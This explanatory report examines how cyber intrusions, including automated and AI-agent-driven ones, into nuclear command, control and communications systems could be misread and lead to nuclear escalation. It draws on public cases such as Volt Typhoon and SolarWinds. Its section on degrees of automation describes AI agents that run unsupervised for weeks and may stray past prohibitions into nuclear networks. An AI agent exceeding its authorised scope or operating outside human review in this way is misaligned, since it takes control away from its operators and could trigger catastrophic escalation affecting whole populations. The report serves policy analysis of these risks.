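# Automated cyber operations against nuclear command systems and the risk of escalation

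## Nuclear command systems, cyber operations and escalation: the basic concepts

A nuclear-armed state needs a way to detect an attack, put its leader in touch with advisers, and carry an order to launch crews. The people, procedures, sensors, computers and communications that do this make up its nuclear command system, which specialists call NC3, for nuclear command, control and communications. Much of it runs on digital networks, or soon will, and states break into each other's networks to spy and occasionally to do damage. The fear is that an intrusion into NC3, at a tense enough moment, could push a government towards using nuclear weapons. That fear is more pressing now that software can do much of the work that human hackers used to do step by step.

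### One warning, from sensor to launch crew

The United States publishes far more about its system than other nuclear-armed states do, so this section uses the American system as its example. Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, describe more than 250 components that grew up over decades without a single design. The Pentagon sorts their work into five functions: situation monitoring, planning, decision-making, force direction and force management. A single missile warning involves all five, though not in that order.

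When a missile is launched in the northern hemisphere, satellites with infrared sensors detect the heat of its engine within minutes. Ground radars in places such as Alaska and Greenland then track it in mid-flight. These sensors and the centres that process their data form the early-warning part of the nuclear command system, and their work is called *situation monitoring*. *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*, a chapter of an official U.S. Department of Defense handbook, describes four steps from detection to judgement. The sensors report an event; analysts combine the report with other intelligence; officers hold voice conferences with the sensor sites to check that the data are valid; and the commander of NORAD, the joint American and Canadian warning command, judges whether North America is under attack. The system looks for two independent sources that work on different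 physical principles, typically infrared and radar, because a fault that affects one is unlikely to affect the other.

*Decision-making* starts when that assessment reaches the president, the secretary of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff over an emergency conference line. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) describes a series of such conferences. The first weighs the warning data, later ones coordinate a response, and the last oversees the sending of orders. The process can stop at any stage. In 1979, when an error with a training tape produced a false warning at NORAD, officials held a threat assessment conference and did not go on to the next stage. On some missile flight paths, officials have only minutes for the whole sequence.

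The president would choose from options that had been planned for years. Analysts select targets and work out which weapons could reach and destroy them, and Strategic Command, the military command in charge of American nuclear forces, can adapt the options as a crisis unfolds. A military aide carries the plans in a briefcase, and the president proves his identity with codes from a card.

The next function is *force direction*, in which command centres send coded Emergency Action Messages to missile silos, bombers and submarines. If the ground centres are lost, the Navy's E-6B aircraft can relay the order and launch land-based missiles itself. Force direction also covers stopping an operation, disabling weapons and preventing an unauthorised launch. *Force management* runs all the time and covers the assignment, training and maintenance needed to have qualified crews and working missiles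 ready when a message arrives.

Cortino and Murphy expect the five functions to blur together in a real crisis. They also stress the "always/never" tension that runs through the whole design. The weapons must always fire when the president orders it and must never fire otherwise, and anything that makes one requirement surer to be met tends to put the other at risk.

The boundaries of this system are hard to define. Some of its links are ordinary telephone lines or commercial satellites. Shanahan (2025), a retired American general, writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that the Air Force alone has over 100 separate NC3 systems, and that a "staggering number" of other networks feed into the nuclear ones or could do so. An intruder may therefore get close to NC3 without intending to.

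### What intruders do

An offensive cyber operation here means any unauthorised entry into another state's computer systems, whether to spy or to disrupt. Acton (2020), in *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation*, uses "offensive" only for operations that do damage and treats espionage separately. The wider sense is more convenient because a state that finds an intruder in its network often cannot tell at first whether the intruder intends to spy or to disrupt.

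Cyber espionage copies data and leaves the system working as before, while a cyberattack alters, blocks or destroys data or equipment. Stuxnet, the virus that the United States and Israel reportedly built for use against Iran's Natanz enrichment plant, attacked both equipment and data. It wrecked centrifuges and sent the plant's operators falsely reassuring readings to hide the cause. The false readings are the more disturbing part for early warning.

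An implant is malicious software that an intruder leaves dormant in a network for later use. Acton points out that ordinary weapons seldom work this way. A state fires a missile when it decides to strike, but it may plant code in peacetime and hope that nobody finds it before a war. A government that finds an implant before an attack faces the problem of attribution, which is working out who carried out an intrusion, with no damage yet to indicate a motive. Establishing the code's purpose can also take time. Even proof that a program can only copy files does not rule out a more harmful attack, because an intruder could use the same vulnerability to install other code until somebody fixes it. From properties like these, Acton derives three ways in which a state might misread an intrusion, by mistaking its purpose, its reach or its author.

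As Acton acknowledges, nuclear networks are almost certainly among the best protected anywhere, but technical experts broadly agree that no network is perfectly secure. This concern is decades old. According to *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* (Schneider 2026), the film *WarGames*, in which a teenager hacks into a military computer, moved President Reagan to order the Pentagon's first study of its cyber vulnerabilities.

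### The fear of being disarmed

Deterrence depends on the threat of retaliation, which is not credible if nothing would survive to carry it out. Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. Submarines at sea and mobile launchers on land provide this capability most reliably because they are hard for an opponent to find.

Counterforce, by contrast, means attacking an opponent's nuclear forces to limit its ability to retaliate. The U.S. Department of Defense defines the term more broadly, as the destruction of an enemy's military capabilities, and lists typical targets ranging from missile silos and submarine bases to command and control centres. Command centres matter here because a state that kept all its missiles could still lose its second strike, at least for some hours, if it could not transmit the launch order.

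Acton argues that cyber operations could serve counterforce through espionage, which might reveal where mobile launchers are hiding, or through an attack that delays an opponent's launch orders. He regards a permanent "kill switch" as fanciful, since a state with enough time would find some analogue way to use its weapons, and thinks a "pause button" is the most an attacker could hope for. A pause could still be useful if the attacker's missiles were already on their way to the opponent's silos. Nobody knows how well any of this would work in war, but the danger of escalation depends more on whether the likely victim believes it might work.

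That belief can produce crisis instability, which is pressure to use nuclear weapons first for fear of losing them. In the extreme case, a state might make a desperate attempt to disarm the other side. Acton thinks a limited use, intended to terrify the opponent into backing down, is more likely. Short of that, a frightened government might issue threats or scatter its mobile launchers, which would make later use more probable. The pressure is strongest on states with small, new arsenals. Schneider cites a 2022 North Korean law that threatens a pre-emptive nuclear war if a fatal attack on important strategic targets appears to be on the horizon.

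Predelegation means giving launch authority in advance to people lower in the chain of command, so that an attacker gains nothing by cutting off the leader. But an officer with this authority could mistake a local communications failure for an attack, and the more officers hold it, the greater the chance that one of them will use it wrongly. Governments keep the details secret. Hays describes an American airborne command post whose senior officer can direct nuclear operations, under classified procedures, if the ground centres are lost. British prime ministers write letters to guide the captains of their missile submarines if all contact is lost. Hays knows of no public evidence that American submarines carry anything similar.

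### Three routes to nuclear use

*Dangerous Thresholds*, a 2008 study by the American research institute RAND for the US Air Force, defines escalation as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold at least one participant considers significant. These thresholds are subjective, so two governments may have different ones and not know it. Schneider distinguishes three routes by which cyber operations might lead to nuclear use.

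Deliberate escalation means choosing to increase the intensity or scope of a conflict to gain an advantage or avoid defeat. For much of the Cold War, American strategy relied on escalating to nuclear weapons to stop a Soviet attack in Europe, because US estimates suggested that Soviet forces would quickly overrun NATO's armies there.

Inadvertent escalation occurs when one side takes an action that it does not mean to be escalatory but that escalates the conflict anyway. In late 1950, after driving the North Korean army out of the south, United Nations forces under American command advanced into North Korea. Washington had considered the possibility that China would intervene and dismissed it, and Beijing's signals that it would were too subtle. China did intervene, and two more years of war followed. The best-known nuclear example is a scenario that the political scientist Barry Posen developed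 in the 1980s. NATO, fighting a purely conventional war, attacks Soviet air-defence radars and hunts Soviet submarines in the Arctic. With its warning system crippled and its submarines dwindling, Moscow begins to fear an American first strike and considers launching its own nuclear weapons while it still can.

Accidental use is nuclear use that no authorised leader chose, such as use caused by a misunderstood order or a failed safety mechanism. It has never happened, but there is a rough parallel in conventional war. On 24 August 1940 a small force of German bombers hit London by mistake. The Royal Air Force raided Berlin the following night, which contributed to Germany's decision to begin the Blitz. RAND counts this as accidental *escalation*, a wider category than accidental use, because only the first step was a mistake and people chose the rest.

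In inadvertent escalation, a leader orders a launch in response to an earlier act that nobody intended as escalation. It is easily confused with accidental use, in which nobody with authority orders anything. The RAND study explains why the difference matters in practice. Threats can deter deliberate escalation but not inadvertent escalation, because the government taking the step does not realise that it faces a choice. It needs an explanation of where the other side's thresholds lie. Preventing accidents requires training, sound procedures and reliable equipment. These remedies can conflict, since reassurance that lowers the risk of inadvertent escalation may persuade an opponent that deliberate escalation is safe. Governments also cannot always explain their thresholds. An American academic could publish the weakness in the Soviet position, but no Soviet leader could have announced it.

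Schneider argues that interfering with a state's control over its weapons tends to lead to deliberate use, while disrupting its information about events tends to lead to inadvertent escalation. In either case, much depends on how the network is laid out. All of this is theory about nuclear crises. Research on how governments have responded to actual cyber operations finds little escalation of any sort, and the two bodies of work have yet to be reconciled.

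### Entanglement

Posen's scenario is possible because the same radars and submarines matter in both conventional and nuclear war. Entanglement is the sharing of sensors, networks or platforms between nuclear and conventional missions. American early-warning satellites are a clear example because they detect both conventional and nuclear missile launches, and American missile defences use early-warning data.

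In a conventional war, an opponent whose conventional missiles were being shot down as they approached American bases would have an ordinary military reason to blind the early-warning satellites or interfere with the computers that process their signals. Doing so would also remove part of the United States' warning of a nuclear attack. American officials might conclude that a nuclear strike was coming, and Acton notes that declared US policy explicitly keeps open the option of a nuclear response to non-nuclear attacks on nuclear command systems.

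Communications satellites raise the same difficulty. Hays observes that the Advanced Extremely High Frequency satellites are formally certified to carry nuclear orders but mostly carry conventional military traffic. An enemy that disrupts them to slow an air campaign also weakens a link the president would need to reach nuclear forces. Acton's *Escalation through Entanglement* describes this danger in the American, Chinese and Russian systems. Both sides in a conventional war would have strong reasons to attack dual-use systems, so either could badly degrade the other's nuclear command system without intending to.

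Entanglement also has an advantage. During the Cold War, American launch warning depended on a handful of satellites that did little else. An enemy had little reason to attack them in a conventional war, but losing even a few would have been devastating. Schneider argues that today's many shared sensors make the loss of any single one far less serious. However, sharing also gives an enemy more reason to attack the sensors in a conventional war.

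### Degrees of automation

An automated offensive tool is software that carries out one or more steps of an intrusion without a human directing each step. The term covers very different kinds of software.

The simplest automated tool is a script that runs one step. A person starts it, reads the result and decides what to do next. A more elaborate tool chains several steps together, following branches that its author wrote in advance. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025) uses "deterministic" for systems in which the same input always produces the same output. The paper is about AI inside nuclear systems, but the idea also applies to cyber tools. A chained tool may run too fast for anyone to intervene, yet a person who has read its code can in principle work out what it will do in a given network. However, intelligence about a target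 network's connections is hard to get and harder to verify, so even a deterministic tool can have effects that nobody predicted.

An AI agent is an AI model that uses software tools to pursue a goal set by its operator. It plans and takes a series of actions, and changes its plan when a step fails. People can no longer tell what it will do by reading its code. Shanahan, writing about military use of agents in general, warns that their initiative makes their behaviour hard to predict or control, and expects that enforcing what an agent must *not* do will be much harder than directing it towards a task. "Stay out of anything nuclear" would be a prohibition of this kind for an agent operating in a foreign military network, and with entangled systems it may be unclear what it covers.

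The most automated systems run for weeks unsupervised. They differ from less automated ones more in how long they go without a human check than in how ingenious they are. An implant with a timer also acts while nobody is watching, but it does only the one thing its author chose. An agent in its third week is making choices about a network without anyone having reviewed them, and the political situation may have changed completely since somebody approved the operation.

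Automating an intrusion differs from automating a launch decision, which has been the main concern of public debate about AI and nuclear weapons. In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi agreed on the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and in 2025 the head of US Strategic Command told the Senate that a human would stay "in the loop" for every action critical to that decision. Cortino and Murphy point out that no treaty binds nuclear-armed states to keep this control. Meanwhile, automation keeps moving into the supporting systems. Mishra and Reiner show that rule-based AI has long helped to identify missile launches, and that NORAD already uses a newer tool to combine data from more than 300 sensors. Shanahan's statement in September 2025 that there was no evidence of any nuclear state intending to put AI directly into its NC3 is therefore too strong.

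This report concerns automated intrusion, which a promise to keep a human in charge of launching does not cover. The president could remain the only person able to order a strike, and every rule about human control could be followed, while another state's software operated in the networks that supply the warning the president would act on.

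## What is publicly known about mutual cyber intrusion between nuclear-armed states

No government appears to have publicly confirmed that a nuclear-armed rival broke into its nuclear command system. Several have confirmed intrusions into related systems, or accused each other of them, but these systems differ in how close they are to nuclear command. Some intruders entered the weapons complex, meaning the agencies, laboratories and factories that design, build and maintain warheads. Others entered conventional military networks, or civilian infrastructure such as power grids and telephone companies.

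A break-in at a telephone company may threaten nuclear command systems more than one at a nuclear weapons agency, though the agency break-in would draw more attention. The company may own a line that carries warning data, while the weapons complex neither detects attacks nor passes on launch orders.

### China and the United States

The best-documented case involves civilian infrastructure. In February 2024 the American cyber-defence agency CISA, the FBI and the NSA jointly warned about Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that they attribute to the Chinese state. According to their advisory, *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*, the group had entered communications, energy, transport and water networks in the United States and its territories, including Guam, an important base for any American operation near Taiwan. It had kept access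 to some of these networks for at least five years. The agencies described its behaviour as "not consistent with traditional cyber espionage" and judged with high confidence that it was preparing to disrupt services in a future crisis. The group mostly relied on stolen credentials and seldom left malicious software behind, so few of its footholds were implants in the strict sense.

None of these networks is known to be part of a nuclear command system, but American forces need them to deploy. According to *Operational Preparation of the Homeland*, published by the US Air Force's Air University, such campaigns are meant to slow American forces in a crisis and shake public confidence in essential services, rather than to destroy aircraft on the ground.

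China publicly blamed the Volt Typhoon intrusions into U.S. infrastructure on a criminal gang, but its officials may have privately acknowledged a role. Benton Institute's *In Secret Meeting, China Acknowledged Role in U.S. Infrastructure Hacks* summarises a Wall Street Journal report that, at a Geneva meeting in December 2024, a Chinese delegation linked the intrusions to growing American support for Taiwan. This evidence is second-hand and comes from anonymous sources. The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *China Sort of Admits to Being Behind Volt Typhoon*, quotes the Journal's caveat that the remarks were "indirect and somewhat ambiguous", though most of the Americans present took them as a tacit admission.

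Beijing makes much the same charge against Washington. In October 2025, China's Ministry of State Security accused the NSA of attacking the National Time Service Center, which keeps China's standard time. Foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian repeated the charge in August 2026, saying that the NSA had put in place the means to disrupt the centre and complaining that the United States had never responded. *China rejects US cyber smear* (Feng, 2026) reported his remarks in the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, and no independent evidence has confirmed them. The accusation is notable because *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (Buchanan and Cunningham, 2020) found that, as of 2020, the Chinese government had not acknowledged any specific intrusion by a foreign state into its government or military networks. Chinese scholars instead cited the documents Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 as evidence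 that the NSA had targeted Chinese military networks.

In July 2025 hackers used a flaw in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-management software, to break into many organisations, including the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after the American warhead stockpile. The Energy Department confirmed the breach on the record (Cyber Daily, *Hackers breach US nuclear weapons agency in Microsoft SharePoint exploitation*, 2025). An unnamed source quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Nuclear Weapons Agency Breached in Microsoft SharePoint Hack* (2025) knew of no loss of sensitive or classified information. Salem (2025), in *Chinese hackers breach NNSA software, Microsoft says*, reported that Microsoft had caught three Chinese groups exploiting the flaw and was still investigating others. Despite that headline, Microsoft was describing the campaign as a whole and did not say who had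 entered the NNSA.

The other case became public on 26 August 2026, when the FBI seized three internet domains that it tied to QTFY, a Chinese hacking group. Defense One (2026), citing court records, reported that the group worked through a private company in Nanjing that sold hacking services to China's military and main civilian intelligence agency. The NSA (2026) listed the defence industry among the targets and described QScan, a platform the group built to scan networks for weaknesses and exploit them.

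The Justice Department's announcement named the Senate, NASA, the Federal Reserve and the Energy Department among the hackers' victims. Two days later, the department changed the wording to "among the targets", because the FBI's sworn affidavit had never claimed that the hackers got into all of them, according to The Next Web's *The Justice Department rewrote its own hacking announcement two days later* (2026). The hackers did breach some of them. Antena 3's *Atac cibernetic masiv în SUA* (2026), a Romanian report based on Reuters, mentions intrusions at three unnamed Energy Department laboratories in August 2024 (The Next Web dates them to September) and thefts of data from defence contractors in May 2024. Attempts on the Senate in March 2026 failed.

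It is unclear whether the three laboratories the hackers entered belong to the nuclear weapons complex. According to the House Select Committee on China's *Containment Breach*, the Department of Energy has 17 national laboratories, of which only three are security laboratories under the National Nuclear Security Administration. Both numbers are three, but that is no reason to think they are the same laboratories.

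China said the QTFY case "lacks evidence and confuses right and wrong", in Lin's words. The United States responded with a police operation. Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, discusses the seizures alongside earlier action against other networks of hijacked devices that Chinese groups used, one of which ran for more than four years before the United States disrupted it in September 2024. These measures take tools away from the hackers and sometimes identify them, but they don't target the people who gave the orders.

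### Russia and the United States

Russian and American hackers have been in each other's networks since at least the late 1990s. In 1998 and 1999, Russian intruders broke into unclassified American networks, an episode investigators called Moonlight Maze. The United States hacked Russian computers in response to find out more. Richard Clarke, one of the White House's top security officials, described the Russian activity as "cyberwar reconnaissance". John Hamre, the deputy secretary of defense, told Congress in a classified briefing that the country was in the middle of a cyber war, but no armed conflict followed.

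In 1998, during a period of tension with Iraq, American officials badly misjudged an intrusion into the US military's logistics and communications networks. A general on the Joint Staff worried that disabling one part of the system could disrupt a whole deployment. Several parts of the government had begun preparing a response before investigators traced the operation, which became known as Solar Sunrise, to three teenagers and their 20-year-old mentor.

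Both of those episodes involved conventional military networks, as did a Russian break-in at the Pentagon in 2015, which the Americans repelled. Ash Carter, then secretary of defense, said it "can't be good for anybody to be inside of our networks", whatever their reasons.

In December 2020 the US Energy Department, which oversees the nuclear weapons complex, found malicious software on its networks after hackers tampered with Orion, a network-management product made by SolarWinds. PubKGroup's *DOE*, a digest of trade news, quotes a department spokeswoman as saying that the software was "isolated to business networks only" and had not affected essential national security functions, including those of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA). Four months later the US government formally blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service and imposed sanctions. Russia denied involvement.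 Official accounts describe the Energy Department breach as espionage on office computers, but the department was reporting its own losses and had an incentive to be reassuring.

Russia and the United States have both reportedly targeted each other's civilian infrastructure. In March 2018 the Department of Homeland Security and the FBI accused Russian government hackers of entering American energy networks. In June 2019 the New York Times reported that the United States had stepped up its intrusions into Russia's power grid and was placing malicious code there. President Trump called the story untrue. If the report was accurate, the United States had code in Russian infrastructure while it was objecting to Russian intrusions into its own, and both countries apparently wanted an option ready in case of war.

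### North Korea's missiles, and two Asian rivals

The publicly reported operations that came closest to nuclear forces were American ones against North Korean missiles. The military calls stopping a missile before it flies "left of launch", referring to the period before launch on a timeline. The New York Times reported in March 2017 that President Obama had ordered the Pentagon in 2014 to step up cyber and electronic strikes on the North Korean missile programme to sabotage test launches in their opening seconds. Many tests then failed, including most of the 2016 flights of the Musudan, an intermediate-range missile.

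New missiles often fail, particularly when a government rushes them, and the newspaper's reporters could not establish how many of North Korea's failures were due to American sabotage. In 2017 North Korea successfully tested missiles of intercontinental range, so any effect was temporary at best. Neither government has confirmed the operations. If they took place, they targeted weapons in development, not the channels that carry launch orders. But North Korean leaders who believe the story could reasonably wonder whether their operational missiles would work.

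Less is publicly known about intrusions outside the United States, partly because American agencies and companies publish so much more. One case was reported in February 2021, when Recorded Future, an American security company, said that a group linked to China had entered the networks of Indian power organisations during a period of border clashes between the two countries. China denied it. The target was again civilian infrastructure, but tensions were considerably higher than in most of the American cases.

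### The command systems themselves

The closest thing to a documented operation against a nuclear command system dates from the Cold War and involved radio rather than computer networks. In the 1980s an American soldier, James Hall, sold secret papers on a US programme called Canopy Wing to East German intelligence. The programme explored ways to disrupt the high-frequency radio links that the Soviet General Staff would have used to direct its forces, including nuclear ones. Benjamin Fischer, a former CIA historian, reconstructed the programme largely from East German sources. It is unknown whether the United States could have made it work. The public learned of the programme only because Hall sold the papers and East Germany later collapsed.

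Chinese military writing suggests that interest in such targets did not end with the Cold War. Buchanan and Cunningham quote a 2013 textbook from the Academy of Military Science, a research institute of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). It describes a future campaign in which the PLA would analyse an adversary's systems for "command and control, intelligence and warning" to choose its means of attack. Although the campaign is conventional, it may still reach nuclear warning systems if the adversary uses the same systems for conventional and nuclear operations.

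Public silence about intrusions into nuclear command systems is weak evidence about whether any have occurred. A government that announced one would be admitting that its deterrent might not work and telling the intruder what it had noticed. The intruder also has a reason for secrecy, as Buchanan and Cunningham point out, because a target that learns which networks are compromised can expel the intruder.

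The public record is biased towards unclassified networks, particularly those with many victims, because companies and civilian agencies hold much of the evidence and other defenders need a warning. A government that finds a single intrusion in a classified military network does not have the same reason to publish. Even the public cases are less settled than they look, as the Justice Department's correction of a voluntary government announcement showed.

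### The cybersecurity dilemma

Ben Buchanan's 2016 book *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* offers one explanation for these cases, which is that states break into each other's networks even when they mainly want to protect themselves.

Buchanan builds on an older idea, the security dilemma. When one state arms to feel safer, its neighbours feel less safe and arm in turn, and everyone may end up worse off even though no one planned an attack. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when other states cannot tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. Buchanan thinks the second condition holds to an unusual degree for hacking.

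A serious cyberattack takes months or years to prepare, so a state that wants the option in a crisis almost certainly has to break into the target's network in peacetime. American doctrine calls this preparation "operational preparation of the environment". A state can develop a nuclear weapon or a cruise missile mostly on its own territory, but it has to develop a cyberattack largely inside the target's network, because the code must suit the particular machines there. Stuxnet, for instance, would have been useless against North Korean centrifuges.

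Even a state that does not want to attack has a reason to break into a rival's networks, because they are the best place to learn what the rival's hackers are planning. The Americans did this during Moonlight Maze, when they entered Russian computers to investigate a Russian intrusion. But a defender who finds foreign hackers cannot easily tell spying from preparation for an attack, and an intrusion that begins as spying can become an attack. There is some evidence that this happened in Russia's first cyberattack on the Ukrainian power grid, in 2015. So the defender assumes the worst, tightens its security, and enters the intruder's networks to see what else is coming. The other side discovers that intrusion and reasons the same way.

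General Paul Nakasone, who led both the NSA and US Cyber Command, the military's hacking force, gave the American version of this reasoning in 2020. He and his adviser Michael Sulmeyer wrote that a more aggressive policy aimed to keep "toeholds from turning into beachheads". To Beijing or Moscow, an American team sent to do this would look very much like preparation for an attack.

The dilemma explains only part of the record. It applies when at least some of the fear is mistaken because one side has taken the other's caution for a threat. If CISA and its partners are right that Volt Typhoon was preparing to disrupt American services, then the Americans who feared this were right, and ordinary military planning for a war over Taiwan better explains that case. The dilemma fits best where spying is a plausible motive. An intrusion into a nuclear command network would be a prime case, since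 any rival would badly want to know what was in it.

### American and Chinese thinking about the risk

Buchanan and Cunningham examined whether the US and Chinese governments understand this danger. The two countries had not had a military crisis since they built up their hacking forces in the mid-2000s, so the researchers could not study how either side behaved in one. Instead, they studied leaders' statements, leaked directives, Chinese military textbooks and how each side approves its cyber operations.

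A government that finds an intruder in an important network during a crisis might react in at least four ways. It might see a serious threat and use force in response, which would be inadvertent escalation. It might decide that the threat is tolerable but use force anyway, to gain an advantage or show resolve. It might dismiss the intrusion as bluster. Or it might take the threat seriously but hold back because the dispute is not worth a war.

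American officials knew that cyber operations could provoke retaliation. Presidential Policy Directive 20, which President Obama signed in 2012 and Edward Snowden leaked in 2013, required agencies to identify foreign targets and develop the means to attack them. It also required the president's approval for any operation, whether espionage or attack, that was "reasonably likely to result in significant consequences", including retaliation against the United States and serious damage to foreign relations. The White House's public fact sheet on the directive mentioned restraint but left out the offensive part.

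President Trump replaced this process in 2018 with a classified memorandum that gave military commanders more freedom. The Joint Staff general responsible for cyber operations said that under the old system "anyone could stop the process along the way". A former deputy head of Cyber Command said that changes in the law had also let it prepare attacks much more broadly against peer competitors, which it could previously do only for counterterrorism. Cyber Command was confident that none of this would provoke retaliation above the threshold of armed conflict. Critics replied that rivals may draw that threshold differently.

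The Chinese evidence is older and less authoritative, and it shows a different gap. PLA writers understood that spying and attacking look alike. The 2013 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, a major text from the Academy of Military Science, calls the working principles of the two "essentially identical" and says that the press of a key can turn surveillance into attack. Xi Jinping similarly warned in 2016 that an intruder could lie hidden in a network for years without anyone knowing "whether it was an enemy or a friend". But the PLA texts do not discuss what might happen if one side discovered the other's hackers during a crisis. Buchanan and Cunningham found this surprising because Chinese strategists had considered other dangers, such as an unauthorised attack by their own forces or a North Korean operation that dragged China into a conflict.

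They concluded that the risk of inadvertent escalation "cannot be dismissed". In their view, the risk was greater because American doctrine and capabilities were more mature than Chinese ones, official talks had poor prospects, and the two countries had no crisis channel specifically for cyber incidents. They conceded that their evidence could also support the opposite conclusion, since China's silence might mean that its strategists had examined the risk and judged it manageable. They thought it more likely that nobody had examined it carefully, but the lack of discussion in published texts cannot show which explanation is right.

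Some of what Buchanan and Cunningham described has changed since. The Geneva meeting, if the reports are accurate, suggests that Chinese officials had at least thought about how their footholds appeared to Americans. The Volt Typhoon advisory also shows that defenders can sometimes tell preparation for an attack from espionage, or believe they can. But that case was relatively easy. Buchanan and Cunningham say that an intrusion into power or water controls is more likely to be preparation for an attack, because those systems hold less worth stealing. This reasoning does not help with a command network, where the intelligence would be extremely valuable.

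### Espionage as normal business

Many specialists think such worries misjudge how governments see hacking. The Chinese text that calls surveillance and attack nearly identical also says that every country carries out cyber reconnaissance, and that the chance of this causing a crisis or war "is not high". Liu Yangyue, of China's National University of Defense Technology, reviewed the data that Western scholars use and found that states hit by cyberattacks do not necessarily assume the worst. *Understanding and countering cyber threats*, from Defense Priorities, an American think tank that favours military restraint, describes most hostile activity online as "an unending intelligence contest" rather than war.

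The cases above mostly support them. Over almost thirty years, the publicly known responses to intrusions have been denials, counter-accusations, indictments, sanctions, domain seizures and more hacking. Intrusion has become routine enough for both governments to involve private companies. QTFY sold its services commercially, and The Next Web reports that the United States recently authorized private firms to run offensive cyber operations abroad.

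This does not settle whether a government would be as relaxed during a military confrontation, with the intruder in a network its nuclear forces depend on. Healey and Jervis (2020), in *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability*, argue that the answer depends on the circumstances. They call a situation stable when a push in one direction produces forces that bring it back, and unstable when each push leads to a bigger one. In quiet times, cyber operations can help keep a situation stable by giving states an option short of fighting. Healey and Jervis suggest that in a serious crisis, the same operations could provoke increasingly large responses.

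Liu was generally calm about the risk, but he warned that a third party's intrusion, discovered by coincidence during a military operation, could set off a crisis that nobody intended. He pointed to Solar Sunrise, a series of intrusions into US military computers that came to light in 1998 while the United States was considering air strikes on Iraq. In that case, the Americans had time to find out that the intruders were teenagers.

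## How a discovered intrusion is read as a sign of intent

Suppose that during a confrontation with a nuclear-armed rival, technicians happen to find unfamiliar code on a network that supports their country's nuclear forces. Whether the discovery sets off a crisis depends on what officials conclude in the hours after it. They will want to know what the code is for, who put it there, whether there is more of it and whether an attack is about to follow. On the first day, the technicians may have no good answer to any of these questions.

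Acton, who co-directs the nuclear policy programme at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, has examined how the answers could go wrong. He thinks these errors are dangerous because the step that starts the trouble may seem fairly harmless to the government that takes it.

### Spying that looks like sabotage

A government can have a purely defensive reason to enter a rival's nuclear networks. In a crisis, each side badly wants to know whether the other is preparing to launch. Satellite photographs and intercepted signals help, but a satellite in low orbit sees a missile base only briefly on each pass, while an intruder inside the command network may be able to watch continuously. If the intelligence agency also thinks detection is unlikely, the operation looks worthwhile.

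Then the other side detects it. Working out what the code can do may take the defenders longer than the crisis allows.

Acton thinks the victim could be alarmed even if it were sure that the intruder was only spying, because the stolen data might help an enemy find its mobile launchers. A state that catches an intruder in its command network also knows for certain that some of its defences have failed, and it may start to fear that a strike is imminent. States seldom learn of such failures from other kinds of spying. For example, a state that camouflages its launchers normally can't know whether the camouflage worked unless somebody attacks them.

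The victim may also mistake spying for sabotage. A government that only wants to watch a rival's missile bases can send unarmed drones rather than armed ones to avoid provoking the rival. Hackers have no equivalent option, because a victim who finds code that can only copy data still learns that there is a way in, which could also be used for sabotage.

The victim's fears after discovering an intrusion depend on its arsenal. China or Russia might conclude that the United States was giving itself the option of blocking their launch orders, and feel pressure to act while the orders could still get through. American officials are more confident that their weapons would survive, so they would be less likely to fear losing them. They might instead take Chinese or Russian spying for a prelude to nuclear use.

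No public case confirms that a government would read a discovered intrusion as a sign of intent to attack. The argument is inferred from how malware works and what governments fear, and in peacetime governments have mostly tolerated each other's spying. The argument is strongest when applied to states that already doubt their ability to retaliate. Acton counts China, Russia and Pakistan among them, and probably North Korea.

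### Code that strays

A cautious government might order its hackers to attack only conventional military networks. Their code could still end up in a nuclear system because of a design flaw, poor intelligence about the target or an operator's mistake. The victim's technicians would find foreign code on a nuclear network and could not tell from its location that it had arrived by accident. The attacker could explain this only by admitting to the conventional operation, and the victim would have little reason to believe that the nuclear intrusion was a mistake.

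Military planners can often estimate the chance that a bomb will miss and hit the building next door, but they are much worse at predicting unintended damage from malware. Foreign networks are hard to map, and attackers can't rehearse because sophisticated malware must be tailored to one target and stops working once the target finds it and fixes the vulnerability. The accuracy of simulations depends on the intelligence used to build them.

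Physically separating nuclear and conventional networks would help, but Acton doubts that the separation is ever complete. Every nuclear-armed state except the United Kingdom has missiles or aircraft that can carry either nuclear or conventional weapons, and each of these could link the two sets of networks. Some states have not tried to separate the networks. The American systems that serve both nuclear and conventional missions probably connect directly to purely conventional ones.

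The chance of an accident like this is hard to estimate for the same reasons that it is hard to prevent. It can happen even if the attacker is not reckless, because ordinary wartime hacking carries this risk against any state whose conventional and nuclear networks overlap.

### The wrong suspect

During the Cold War, American strategists occasionally speculated that China might fire a nuclear weapon at one or both superpowers during a confrontation, hoping they would blame and destroy each other. This became known as catalytic war. Acton calls those fears absurd, since a nuclear holocaust would have been a disaster for China even as a bystander. He thinks hacking has made catalytic war plausible because one could now start without anyone intending it.

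Several states may be preparing for war with the same adversary at once. China, Russia and North Korea, for example, all have reasons to get into American nuclear systems. During a confrontation with Russia, American technicians could find an implant that Chinese hackers left two years earlier, and the code might not show who planted it. Attribution generally improves with time, but a crisis may not allow enough of it, and officials may feel they have to act as though the opponent they are confronting is responsible. In the Solar Sunrise case of 1998, Richard Clarke recalled, officials "assumed" that Baghdad was behind intrusions that turned out to be the work of teenagers.

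In *Thermonuclear Cyberwar*, Gartzke and Lindsay (2016) expect attribution to be fairly easy in a crisis, because the crisis itself sharply narrows the list of suspects. They concede that being fooled by a "false flag" operation, which a third party disguises as someone else's, could have severe consequences.

Officials went wrong in 1998 by narrowing their list of suspects. The crisis made them more confident without giving them any evidence about the code. This mistake matters more when a state has several capable enemies. If only one foreign government has both the skill and the motive, the obvious suspect is usually the right one, but the United States faces at least three such governments.

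It is also unclear how violently a government would react to the wrong suspect. Officials who know their attribution is uncertain may hold back. But an intrusion into nuclear command could look like the start of an attempt to destroy the whole arsenal, whereas China could have fired only a small number of weapons in the Cold War scenario.

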